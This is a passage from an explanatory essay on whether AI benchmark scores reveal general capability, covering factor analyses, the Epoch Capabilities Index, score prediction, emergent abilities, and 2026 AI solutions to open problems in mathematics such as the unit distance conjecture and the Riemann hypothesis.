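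Nine of the 12 tests came from MMLU, the multiple-choice exam on which practice with the format raises scores, and three tests of factual knowledge correlated with one another at 0.98 or more. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that this narrow range of tests may have inflated the factor. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflict between findings of three factors and findings of one to studies that do not meet the preconditions of factor analysis, such as having tests diverse enough to cover the relevant abilities.

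Later studies also found a dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on 10 common benchmarks. The paper treats this partly as a fault in the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that the main dimension accounts for only about half of the variation in models' benchmark scores. Every benchmark with a large weight on this dimension has a positive weight, so a model that ranks higher on it tends to score higher on all of those benchmarks. The second dimension, which is only borderline significant, gives positive weight to tests of office work and computer use, and negative weight to tests of video, visual physics and very hard mathematics. On this dimension, which the title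 calls "Claudiness", Anthropic's Claude models filled the top five places and OpenAI's models filled the bottom five.

The general factor may also change over time. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, used four benchmarks and found that the main dimension accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024. For models from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to release models trained to reason at length, it accounted for 64%. Krakauer concludes that AI is becoming more specialized even as it improves generally. But the earlier group had eight models and the later one had four, and with four models the main dimension must account for at least a third of the variation whatever the scores are. When Krakauer instead added the models one by one to a single growing sample, the share stayed above 90%.

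### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI turns the general dimension into a published number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / ( 1 + e^[−α × (C − D)] )

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the steepness of the curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On the paper's scale, GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77 and GPT-5 has 2.65. If a benchmark had a difficulty of 2.2 and a steepness of 2, GPT-4o would score about 30% and GPT-5 about 71%. With a steepness of 6, they would score about 7% and 94%.

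The researchers fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This lets them compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose an old model took only easy tests, a new model took only hard ones, and a third model took both. The third model's scores show how much harder the hard tests are, which puts the other two on the same scale.

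According to Epoch AI, the current version uses 41 benchmarks and requires at least four scores for each model. Its units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The 2025 paper used a different scale, on which Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models had been gaining about 0.55 units a year, similar to the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

A 20-point gain does not necessarily mean the same increase in ability everywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where assumptions in the statistical model determine the size of each step. Scores also depend on which benchmarks are included. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight, even though the models stayed the same.

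Still, the index predicts something other than benchmark scores. The research group METR estimates models' "time horizon", which is how long people need for tasks that a model can complete at a set success rate. Ho and colleagues fitted the relation between capability, as measured by the index, and time horizon on about 60% of the models with a known time horizon, then tested it on the rest. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation in time horizon (on a logarithmic scale). Scores on individual benchmarks accounted for a median of 62% across the 18 benchmarks with enough data. This supports the idea that some distortions in single benchmarks cancel out in a large collection.

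Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on the SWE-bench Verified coding test than the index predicted, and several Claude models scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues see this as weak evidence that the two companies train for different strengths.

### Predicting scores that are missing

A more direct test of the objection is to hide some scores and try to predict them. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) reduced standard benchmark scores to a few dimensions and used these to predict performance on other tasks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, tried to predict any missing score from whichever scores were available. They collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which filled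 23% of the possible combinations. Their program, BenchPress, makes a prediction by adding four parts:

prediction = overall average + model's usual advantage + benchmark's usual level + correction

The correction uses two dimensions because adding more made the predictions worse. One measures general capability, and the other mainly separates types of task. BenchPress adds the parts of each prediction on a stretched scale, where the step from 98% to 99% is larger than the step from 50% to 51%, and then converts the sum back to a percentage.

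When the researchers hid half of each model's scores, BenchPress predicted them with a median error of 4.6 points. It ranked pairs of models correctly 92% of the time when their true scores on a benchmark were at least 5 points apart. A model's known scores therefore predict its missing scores on existing benchmarks fairly well.

Scores are harder to predict for newly released models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the scores of each of 27 models using only data from models released earlier, plus a few of the new model's own scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one of the new model's scores, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. The last two figures understate the error, because the researchers counted each revealed score as a prediction with zero error. If a model has 25 known scores and the researchers reveal ten, ten of the 25 errors are automatically zero, and the median is the third-smallest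 of the 15 real errors. The figure for one revealed score is barely affected.

BenchPress also always had other models' scores on the target benchmark. Its predictions got worse when the researchers removed most of those scores, or removed benchmarks that closely tracked the target. A new kind of problem may have neither scores from other models nor benchmarks that closely track it.

*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) comes closer to predicting an unseen test. It predicts models' scores on school arithmetic problems in a language whose scores the researchers left out of the statistical fit. Only the language was new, since the arithmetic was of a familiar kind. The typical error was 6 points for an individual model and 3.2 points for the average across models. Some errors were much larger. Apertus-70B, for example, scored 23% in English when its size and the features of the language implied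 75%.

*Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models (2025)* tried predicting scores from a written description of a test, without running anything. Seven doctoral students made 20 predictions each and missed by an average of 19.6 points. Guessing the average score every time would have missed by 21.7. These figures come from different models and tests and use different kinds of average, so the comparison is only rough:

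| Score to predict | Information available | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| A missing score on an existing benchmark | Half of the model's scores, and other models' scores on that benchmark | 4.6 |
| A new model's score on an existing benchmark | One of its scores, and earlier models' scores | 9.2 |
| Arithmetic in a new language | The same models' scores in other languages | 6.0 |
| A test known only from its description | The description | 19.6 |

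Scores on existing benchmarks predict scores on a new one well when it resembles tests that many models have taken, but these studies give little reason to expect equally accurate predictions for an unfamiliar kind of problem.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos searched for the five benchmarks that best predict the rest of a model's scores, and ARC-AGI-1 was among them. This is some evidence of a closer link between performance on ordinary benchmarks and on new kinds of problems, because ARC-AGI-1 was designed to measure how models handle unfamiliar puzzles. The finding holds at least as of May 2026, when developers had had years to prepare for the test.

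### Why the scores rise together

A general factor shows that scores vary together, but it doesn't explain why. Krakauer notes a similar dispute about human intelligence. Spearman thought the general factor was a real mental power, but later psychologists showed that many separate but overlapping processes could produce the same correlations.

Epoch AI's post on Claudiness describes two possible explanations, "deep" and "contingent", for why AI models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. In the deep case, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises that ability improves the model at everything. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things.

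If a company spent equally on mathematics, coding and image recognition every year, its scores on all three would rise together even if none of this work helped with anything else. A company with three times the budget would be ahead on all three. Factor analysis would find a strong general factor, but this would give no reason to expect a good result on a fourth task that neither company had prepared for.

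Scores on different benchmarks rise together partly because newer models are better. Epoch AI warns that correlations tend to be higher between benchmarks that cover models from many years, because an old model ranks below a recent one on nearly any test. Krakauer tried to remove this effect by fitting a straight line to scores over time on each of five benchmarks and analysing how far each model was above or below the line. The main dimension still accounted for 77% of the variation, down from 90%. Release dates therefore don't fully explain the general factor, but this result doesn't rule out differences in companies' budgets as an explanation.

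Model size also helps explain why scores on different benchmarks are correlated, since larger models tend to do better on many tests. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies is largely a stand-in for size. Kearns built a statistical model in which size affects abilities and abilities affect scores. It predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than the existing method that extracts abilities directly from scores. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the number of parameters correlated at 0.54 with the general factor, so size was important but left much of the factor unexplained.

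If making a model larger improves many of its abilities, that is some evidence for the deep explanation, because one change has produced many improvements. Epoch AI finds some evidence for the contingent explanation in the 2025 Claude models. Anthropic had focused on coding and agents, and without further investment the models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on training material for particular industries, which they would have less reason to do if general improvement were enough. Epoch AI considers neither point conclusive.

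Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning skill a system has built up through training. They mention a challenge that the psychologist Douglas Detterman posed in 2011, after IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. In this challenge, experts on human intelligence would write a new set of tests for a computer to take. In the harder version, nobody could give the computer extra data or programs after seeing the tests. Ilić and Gignac think language models partly meet this condition, because developers are not supposed to train on benchmark questions. That seems generous, given how much developers can train models on the same type of task without using the questions.

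Even someone who cannot decide between the deep and contingent explanations should give old scores some weight. Suppose the two are equally likely. If the deep explanation is right, a large gain on old benchmarks raises the chance of solving some new kind of problem from 10% to 40%. If the contingent one is right, the chance stays at 10%. The overall chance therefore rises from 10% to 25%. These numbers are invented, but the gain is relevant as long as there is a real chance that the deep explanation is right.

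The choice of benchmarks also limits the objection. Epoch AI looks for tests that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used, and its index needs scores between 0 and 1. Tests that meet these requirements are not a random sample of the problems an AGI would face. Ilić and Gignac's study included no tests of spatial ability, short-term memory or speed.

Problems that no model can solve also contribute nothing to the correlations, because a correlation requires some models to do better than others. Correlations are therefore least informative about a new kind of problem just before the first system solves it. Epoch AI proposes checking whether an uncontaminated and unusual benchmark correlates with general capability. ARC-AGI-3 might have served for this check when it came out, but the leading models all scored below 1%, which left hardly any difference to compare.

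### Abilities that appear suddenly

Sudden improvements would also make it harder to predict new successes from old scores. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They said nobody could predict such abilities just by extrapolating from smaller models. Typically, models score no better than chance up to a certain size, and the next larger models do much better.

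In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes their argument that the jumps appear under all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly right answer. They found that measures that register partial progress, such as the probability the model gives to each correct piece of the answer, improve smoothly with scale.

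Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. If a task has ten steps, every step must be right and mistakes on different steps are independent, the chance of passing is the accuracy per step raised to the tenth power:

| Accuracy per step | Chance of passing 10 steps | Chance of passing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3% | Almost 0% |
| 80% | 11% | Almost 0% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
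| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Raising a model's accuracy per step from 90% to 99% takes it from failing most ten-step tasks to passing most of them. On a 100-step task, a model with 90% accuracy per step seems to have no ability at all. Someone who sees only the final score could easily mistake better reliability for a new skill.

A "new ability" of this sort is an improvement in an old one if earlier models could already do each step fairly well and their accuracy on the steps roughly predicts how often they complete the whole task. Someone who had measured the steps could then have predicted the success, so it adds little to the evidence from the older, smoother scores, even if it is very useful to people who need the task done.

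The same reasoning fails if a model could not do one of the steps at all. Suppose each task has ten steps, and a model does nine of them with 99% accuracy but can never do the tenth. It passes no tasks. If a later model also does the tenth with 99% accuracy, it passes about 90% of them. Gradual improvement can produce a jump of the same size, but here the later model can do something that earlier models could not.

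Checking its own work can also make a model much better at long tasks. A model with 90% accuracy per step that notices and corrects nine out of ten of its mistakes gets 99% of steps right. Its chance of passing a ten-step task rises from 35% to 90%, although it is no better at getting a step right on the first attempt. If earlier models could not find their own mistakes, this is a new ability that would also help with many other tasks.

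Researchers cannot tell these cases apart from the final score, so they have to measure the steps and the correction of mistakes separately. This is harder with an unfamiliar problem, where choosing the steps may be most of the difficulty. Solving a problem is much easier for a person who is told which ten calculations to do than for one who has to discover them.

Later work has not settled the dispute. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes a reply by Du and colleagues, who compared models by pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text during its initial training. They found that some abilities appear only once the loss falls to a certain point, even with smoother scoring. The paper also describes a study by Lu and colleagues, who attribute supposedly emergent abilities to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning (picking up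 a task from examples in the prompt). If they are right, many apparently separate new abilities may come from improvement in a few shared ones, which would support the deep explanation of the general factor.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, discusses whether an ability should still count as emergent if it appears suddenly under pass-or-fail scoring but improves steadily under a finer measure. For judging progress toward AGI, it matters more whether anyone could have chosen the finer measure in advance. A smooth curve that researchers find after a success explains the success, but the curve could have helped them predict it only if they had known beforehand which steps to measure.

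The same difficulty affects the Epoch Capabilities Index. Sudden rises in scores are consistent with the index, because its S-shaped curves allow steady growth in capability to produce a sudden rise on a steep benchmark. But while every model is still on the flat lower part of the curve, researchers have little information about the benchmark's difficulty. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason, which would make a model's first success on one of them look further away than it is.

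## AI solutions to unsolved problems in mathematics and science

Every person and earlier AI system that tried to solve an unsolved problem failed, so no model can have been trained on the answer. In 2026 AI systems solved hundreds of such problems, most of them in mathematics. Memorized solutions can't explain these successes, but practice on published proofs might. A solved conjecture may be a new kind of problem, or it may be a harder case of a familiar kind, proving a given statement.

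How much of the solution the system already had matters more than the label, as with Chollet's generalization difficulty. Mathematicians who have studied the 2026 results can roughly estimate how much that was.

### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found more pairs by rescaling the grid. Since 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², a point in the middle of a large grid has 16 others at distance √65. Shrinking the grid so that this distance becomes 1 gives nearly 8n pairs. Numbers that are the sum of two squares in more ways give even more pairs, and the total grows like n^(1 + c/log log n).

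The extra term in that exponent approaches zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, meaning that for any fixed δ > 0, the number of pairs would stay below n^(1 + δ) once n is large enough.

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved this conjecture by proving that, for some fixed δ > 0, infinitely many values of n allow at least n^(1 + δ) pairs. OpenAI had run the model, a general-purpose reasoning model, on a collection of Erdős's questions, without training it specifically for mathematics or aiming it at this problem.

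The model's method starts from Erdős's grid. Its points correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Erdős in effect stayed with this number system and used more and more primes to get extra pairs. The model instead kept the primes fixed and moved through an infinite sequence of larger number systems, each of which gives a set of points in the plane.

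*Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, contains a shorter version of the proof and comments from each of the nine mathematicians involved. Most of the proof's ingredients were already in the literature. Number theorists had long known how to build the sequences of number systems it uses, and others had used them to design codes and pack spheres. Will Sawin, one of the nine, explains that people missed the connection because the calculation gives Erdős's result again with any single number system, so nothing suggests that changing the system will help. Jacob Tsimerman had once looked for a counterexample and thought of letting the systems grow, but considered this a "very scary dynamic" that often fails.

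The model produced the proof in one attempt, and people then improved it. They found that one prime was enough, though the model had used several. The original proof gave no value for δ, and Sawin showed that δ = 0.014 works. People also found closely related work that the model's paper had not properly cited. They checked the argument by reading it, and this went fairly smoothly because the argument is only a few pages long.

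The nine experts disagree about how original the model's counterexample was. Arul Shankar thinks it shows that models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. Melanie Matchett Wood believes the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent studying the model's. But nobody had a reason to assemble that group, since nearly everyone believed the conjecture.

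### How long a hint an expert would need

Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest hint, in bits, that would let an expert reconstruct it. This is close to the algorithmic complexity of the proof given everything experts know. An expert can do without a hint of k bits by trying all 2^k possible hints, so Gowers adjusts the measure to something like

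difficulty = 2^k + t

where t is the time needed to reconstruct the proof with the hint.

For the unit distance problem, the first hint might be "look for a counterexample", which is only one bit of information but a valuable one, because so few people expected a counterexample to exist. The second might be to generalize the best known construction. Sawin suggested a third, which amounts to trying ever larger number systems while keeping the primes small. Gowers guesses that the full hint would be fairly short. He thinks Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related result, about the number of distinct distances between points, would need a considerably longer hint because it used several surprising ideas.

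Each extra bit in a hint doubles the number of ideas a system must try without it. A system that can try about a thousand ideas can manage without a 10-bit hint, and one that can try about a million can manage without a 20-bit hint. Trying many ideas can therefore replace a small amount of insight, but no feasible amount of blind search would replace a 100-bit hint.

By this measure, the unit distance result looks like a solution to a hard problem of a familiar kind. The model had learned the relevant number theory in training, and it persisted with an approach that people had little reason to try. The result still went beyond what earlier systems could do, and Gowers wrote that no previous AI proof had come close. He also called his estimate of the hint's length wild speculation, and bet that AI would soon solve many problems that people would find harder to explain away.

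### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In the logic problem 3-SAT, the task is to find out whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies every condition in a list. Each condition involves three variables, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". With n variables there are 2^n choices, or about 10^30 for 100 variables. Methods faster than trying every choice have existed for decades. But under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, every method needs time of at least 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero.

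OpenAI announced in October 2026 that its AI had refuted the hypothesis by finding a faster algorithm. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog by the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives the running time. Apart from smaller factors, it is 2 raised to a multiple of

n × log log n / √(log n)

Under the hypothesis, the exponent divided by n could never fall below c. Here it falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. These values use logarithms to base 2 and assume that the multiple is 1:

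| Number of variables | Exponent divided by n |
|---|---|
| 2^64 | 0.75 |
| 2^256 | 0.50 |
| 2^1,024 | 0.31 |
| 2^65,536 | 0.06 |

The result has no practical use as it stands. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the original paper's settings that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses. The observable universe contains roughly 2^266 atoms. The result also gives nothing new for some other famous hard problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Its importance is theoretical, because many results about how hard other problems are had assumed that the hypothesis was true.

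An internal Claude model also found a refutation. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, in 14 million tokens (word fragments) of output. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on presenting the result.

The method's novelty is harder to judge. Anthropic's paper cites 92 earlier works, including several on the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. This suggests that the algorithm, like the unit distance proof, combines existing ideas from distant fields. Two companies' models also reached the result independently in the same month, so a fairly short hint would probably have been enough for systems of that generation to find the missing step. General belief in the hypothesis may also have discouraged people from looking for such an algorithm.

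Both companies' results came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. People still have to check that the formal statement being proved means what it should. Szeider checked the statement in OpenAI's version and found it correct, though its bound is slightly weaker than the paper's. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days, and OpenAI arranged for Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams to verify and study the original. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "raw research data" that experts still have to turn into understanding.

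### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which is the sum 1/1^s + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + ..., extended to nearly all complex numbers s. The hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood cases, the function is zero only where the real part of s is exactly 1/2. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that this gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes can differ from its expected value. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the standard estimate is off by about 38,000. If the hypothesis is true, the error there is at most about 1.1 million, and a similar bound holds for every larger number.

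Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) describes how a staff member who was not a mathematician asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. In Gowers's terms, 650 blind attempts can replace a hint of only about nine bits. On a second try, Claude coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half. Anthropic reported that Claude still didn't prove the hypothesis but did improve a longstanding lower bound on the share of zeros that satisfy it.

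On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis made with Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean with no accompanying paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. It also summarizes a Quanta Magazine article that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert-guided work with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

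Alpöge's guidance amounted to a long series of hints, and nobody has measured their total length. The proof is therefore better evidence of how deep a result Claude can reach with an expert than of what it can do alone. A comparison with August doesn't isolate the effect of his guidance, because the time spent was also very different and the model may have been different too.

The checking was unusually thorough. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities behind Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, confirmed that the formal statement is the right one, that the code compiles and proves that exact statement, and that several independent checking programs accept the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, recompiled all 175,187 files and found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

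These checks show that the hypothesis is true, but they reveal little about how new the ideas are. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Rubinstein's 265-page working guide, written with several AI models, reduces the proof to one main inequality and then to thirteen further statements, none of which it proves outright. A version of 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length, appeared on 25 November and also passed Rubinstein's checks, so much of the original was evidently padding. Until people can follow what remains, nobody can say whether it contains a step as surprising as those in Guth and Katz's proof.

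### Counterexamples and proofs

Gowers first misheard the news about unit distances and thought that the model had proved Erdős's conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether "it would be all over for mathematicians very soon", and was relieved the next morning to learn that the model had disproved it. He reasoned that a computer might find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, whereas a proof seemed to need a major new idea.

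Some counterexamples take more than luck to find. In July 2026 the AI model Fable helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when polynomial equations can be run backwards. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao noted that it is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find it. In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar reports in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) that the main result has a Lean proof.

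Gasarch had suggested in May that the unit distance result might be a "perfect storm", a rare case where the answer was a counterexample and the necessary mathematics was already known. Gasarch (2026) withdrew this suggestion four months later in *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*, after OpenAI had solved ten more open problems and then a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations of fluid flow. He now thinks the distinction between proofs and counterexamples may be an illusion. The unit distance disproof had to cover infinitely many sets of points, which makes it close to a general theorem. He also suspects that 99% of all theorems use only known mathematics.

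The matrix multiplication results of autumn 2026 further weaken the "only counterexamples" view. Multiplying two n by n tables of numbers takes about n^ω steps, and in October OpenAI's AI found a method that lowered the best known value of ω to 2.25. In November OpenAI showed that no method of a standard type can do better, which meant ruling out infinitely many methods that nobody had thought of. In Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), Gasarch writes that he had expected either a further improvement or a long period with no new results, and had never considered that 2.25 might be proved optimal.

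### The problems that AI did not solve

A list of solved problems leaves out the failures. In *Open No More*, Fortnow (2026) reports that OpenAI's release in early October contained 722 manuscripts on 372 major open problems, but that the AI had solved under 10% of the problems it received, which implies that it received more than 3,700. Daniel Litt, one of the nine mathematicians who studied the unit distance proof, points out that the best autonomous results so far have come from working through whole lists of problems this way, whereas a person picks a few questions and tries to understand them deeply. Wood adds that a success shows nothing about the times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong.

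A system with a 1% chance of solving any given famous problem would probably fail on one chosen in advance, but if it attempted 4,000, it would solve about 40 on average. Some problems stay open because they require a new theory, and others because nobody with the right knowledge has studied them carefully. A system that works through a long list will mostly solve the second kind. Several hundred solutions therefore show that the system is very useful, but they show less about whether it can solve a problem chosen because it seemed to need something new.

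In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warnings about advanced AI, argues that the Riemann hypothesis differs from earlier results because it was the challenge people had most often named in advance as a warning sign. He says the earlier results might have been famous problems that happened to be easy for AI. According to Scientific American, most serious mathematicians thought the Riemann hypothesis so unapproachable that they would never attempt it.

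Naming a problem in advance prevents anyone from picking an easy one afterwards, but a narrow system can still succeed, as Deep Blue did at chess. The Riemann proof is better evidence of progress toward general AI than Deep Blue's victory, since Claude also writes software and answers questions on nearly any subject. However, it is unclear how much the proof depended on features that mathematics shares with few other fields.

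### Knowledge and exact feedback

The ARC Prize Foundation gave one account of those features in April 2026, before any of the three results. It argued that today's reasoning models can automate any domain if their initial training covers enough knowledge of it and the domain provides exact feedback on whether an answer is correct.

Mathematics meets both conditions. Centuries of proofs are available as text, and a program such as Lean can check a model's answers to practice exercises, so developers can train models on mathematics much as they can on ARC puzzles. A model's solution to an open problem therefore results from very broad preparation. The foundation considered this dependence on knowledge a key reason such models fall short of AGI, because it holds that human reasoning is not limited by knowledge of a domain.

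Results outside pure mathematics mostly fit this account. OpenAI's October announcement included a physics result on whether quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that binds quarks together, exists as a consistent mathematical theory, a question that a proof can settle without a laboratory. Genewein and colleagues list other recent achievements, such as moving a 500,000-line program to a new programming language in under two weeks and finding nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. A computer can test for success in both. Their list also includes AI proposals for new uses of existing drugs, but these still have to succeed in patients.

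One weakness of the account is that nobody has defined "enough" knowledge, so after any success one can say that the model must have had it. The contrast with people also seems overstated for research mathematics. No one could have found the unit distance counterexample without years of study in algebraic number theory, and Tsimerman, who had the knowledge, didn't find it. The ARC games are also hard to explain on this account, since models mastered them within months without needing specialist knowledge, though practice on similar games may have helped.

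After the autumn's proofs, the foundation changed its view of what AI can and cannot do. Faisal reports that the foundation now thinks leading AI can exhaustively work through open problems once someone has formalized them, but that an "invention gap" remains on tasks that require new ideas and not just the application of known ones. ARC-AGI-4, which the foundation hopes to launch in the first quarter of 2027, will target this gap.

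The designers of such a test will need a way to tell a new idea from a new combination of old ones. If Gasarch is right about 99% of theorems, most mathematicians rarely invent anything in the strict sense either. Hint length is a more workable criterion because it makes inventiveness a matter of degree. The more an expert would have to be told before finding a step, the more inventive the step is. No list of open problems tests activities such as building theories, choosing definitions and asking good questions. Gowers expects AI to reach a high level at those soon too.

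### Why some see evidence of generality

Others think these results required abilities that should carry over to other fields. The model that produced the unit distance proof was general-purpose, and it connected two areas of mathematics that few people combine. OpenAI argues that a model that can keep a long argument coherent and link distant ideas will also be useful in biology, engineering and medicine, but the proof doesn't test that prediction.

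Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. He and the foundation both tie success to reliable checking, but they differ over how much important work can be checked that way. If most work that people value has a reliable check, or a good substitute for one, a system limited to checkable problems could still come close to AGI as defined by range. If much of that work has neither, success in mathematics is a misleading guide to progress toward AGI.

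Supporters of the broader reading also point out that almost nobody expected these results. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, put the unit distance conjecture on a top-ten list about a month before the model disproved it, and had not expected a solution so soon. On 1 September Gasarch and Fortnow agreed that an AI solution to a Millennium Prize Problem might take a while, and OpenAI announced one a week later. A week before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, forecasters still expected it around 2035.

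Observers' surprise at a solution is some evidence that the systems have abilities the observers didn't expect, but it could also mean that they overestimated how hard the problems were. Experts who have read the unit distance proof lean partly towards the second explanation. It isn't clear which explanation applies to the Riemann hypothesis, because experts can't yet follow the proof.

### The 1911 test

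Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test that avoids some of these difficulties. As The Free Press Journal reports in *'It's Soon'* (2026), developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

The answer would be absent from the training data, as with an open problem, but the examiners would already know and understand it, so they could judge how much of the solution was available in advance. That is very hard to do for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The task also differs from settling an open conjecture, where someone has already written down the exact statement to prove or disprove. In 1911 nobody had written down the equations of general relativity, and few physicists thought that gravity needed a theory of that kind.

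Many of the ideas and observations behind general relativity already existed in 1911. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905, and two years later had the idea that a person in a falling box cannot feel gravity. Mathematicians had developed the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory allows. The system would have to connect these, treat gravity as the curvature of space and time, and find equations that give the right figure for Mercury. Like the unit distance proof, this would combine known tools, but an expert in 1911 would probably have needed a much longer hint.

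The test also distinguishes fairly well between the competing interpretations. If models can only solve well-posed problems with exact feedback, such a system should fail, because the evidence available in 1911 provided few ways to check a theory of gravity. Mercury's orbit was one, but astronomers did not measure the bending of starlight by the Sun until 1919. If the ability behind the 2026 proofs is more general, the system should have a reasonable chance.

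Running the test fairly would be difficult. Text from before 1911 is a small fraction of what today's models train on, so a failure might only show that the system had too little training data. Later knowledge could leak in through modern introductions to old books or wrongly dated documents. The examiners could also give the answer away. Asking whether gravity might be a form of curvature would reveal most of the idea, and even "find a better theory of gravity" points to a problem that most physicists of the time were not working on.

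Examiners could measure how much help a system needs by starting with a vague prompt and adding hints one at a time until it succeeds. Repeating the test with other cutoff dates and other discoveries would reduce the effect of a lucky guess or a single leaked document. If a system needed few hints across many such cases, its success would be hard to attribute to practice, since its developers could not have prepared it with examples of the theories it had to find.

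## Trials on open-ended work

Most paid work has a less clearly defined goal than an unsolved conjecture, which comes with an exact statement to prove, or an ARC game, which ends when the player wins. A client may not know what they want until they see a draft, the facts may be scattered across files and colleagues, and often only another person can judge whether the result is good enough. AI systems may fail under these conditions in ways that no benchmark reveals, so some researchers have begun to test them on such work.

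### Long tasks, closely observed

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) that benchmark scores may overstate what a model can do for its users. Benchmarks favour tasks that people can specify precisely and a program can grade, and developers can easily optimize for such tasks. Scores may also understate what a model can do, because researchers usually run benchmarks on small budgets with short time limits. A model that fails at a task with $5 of computing might complete it with $500.

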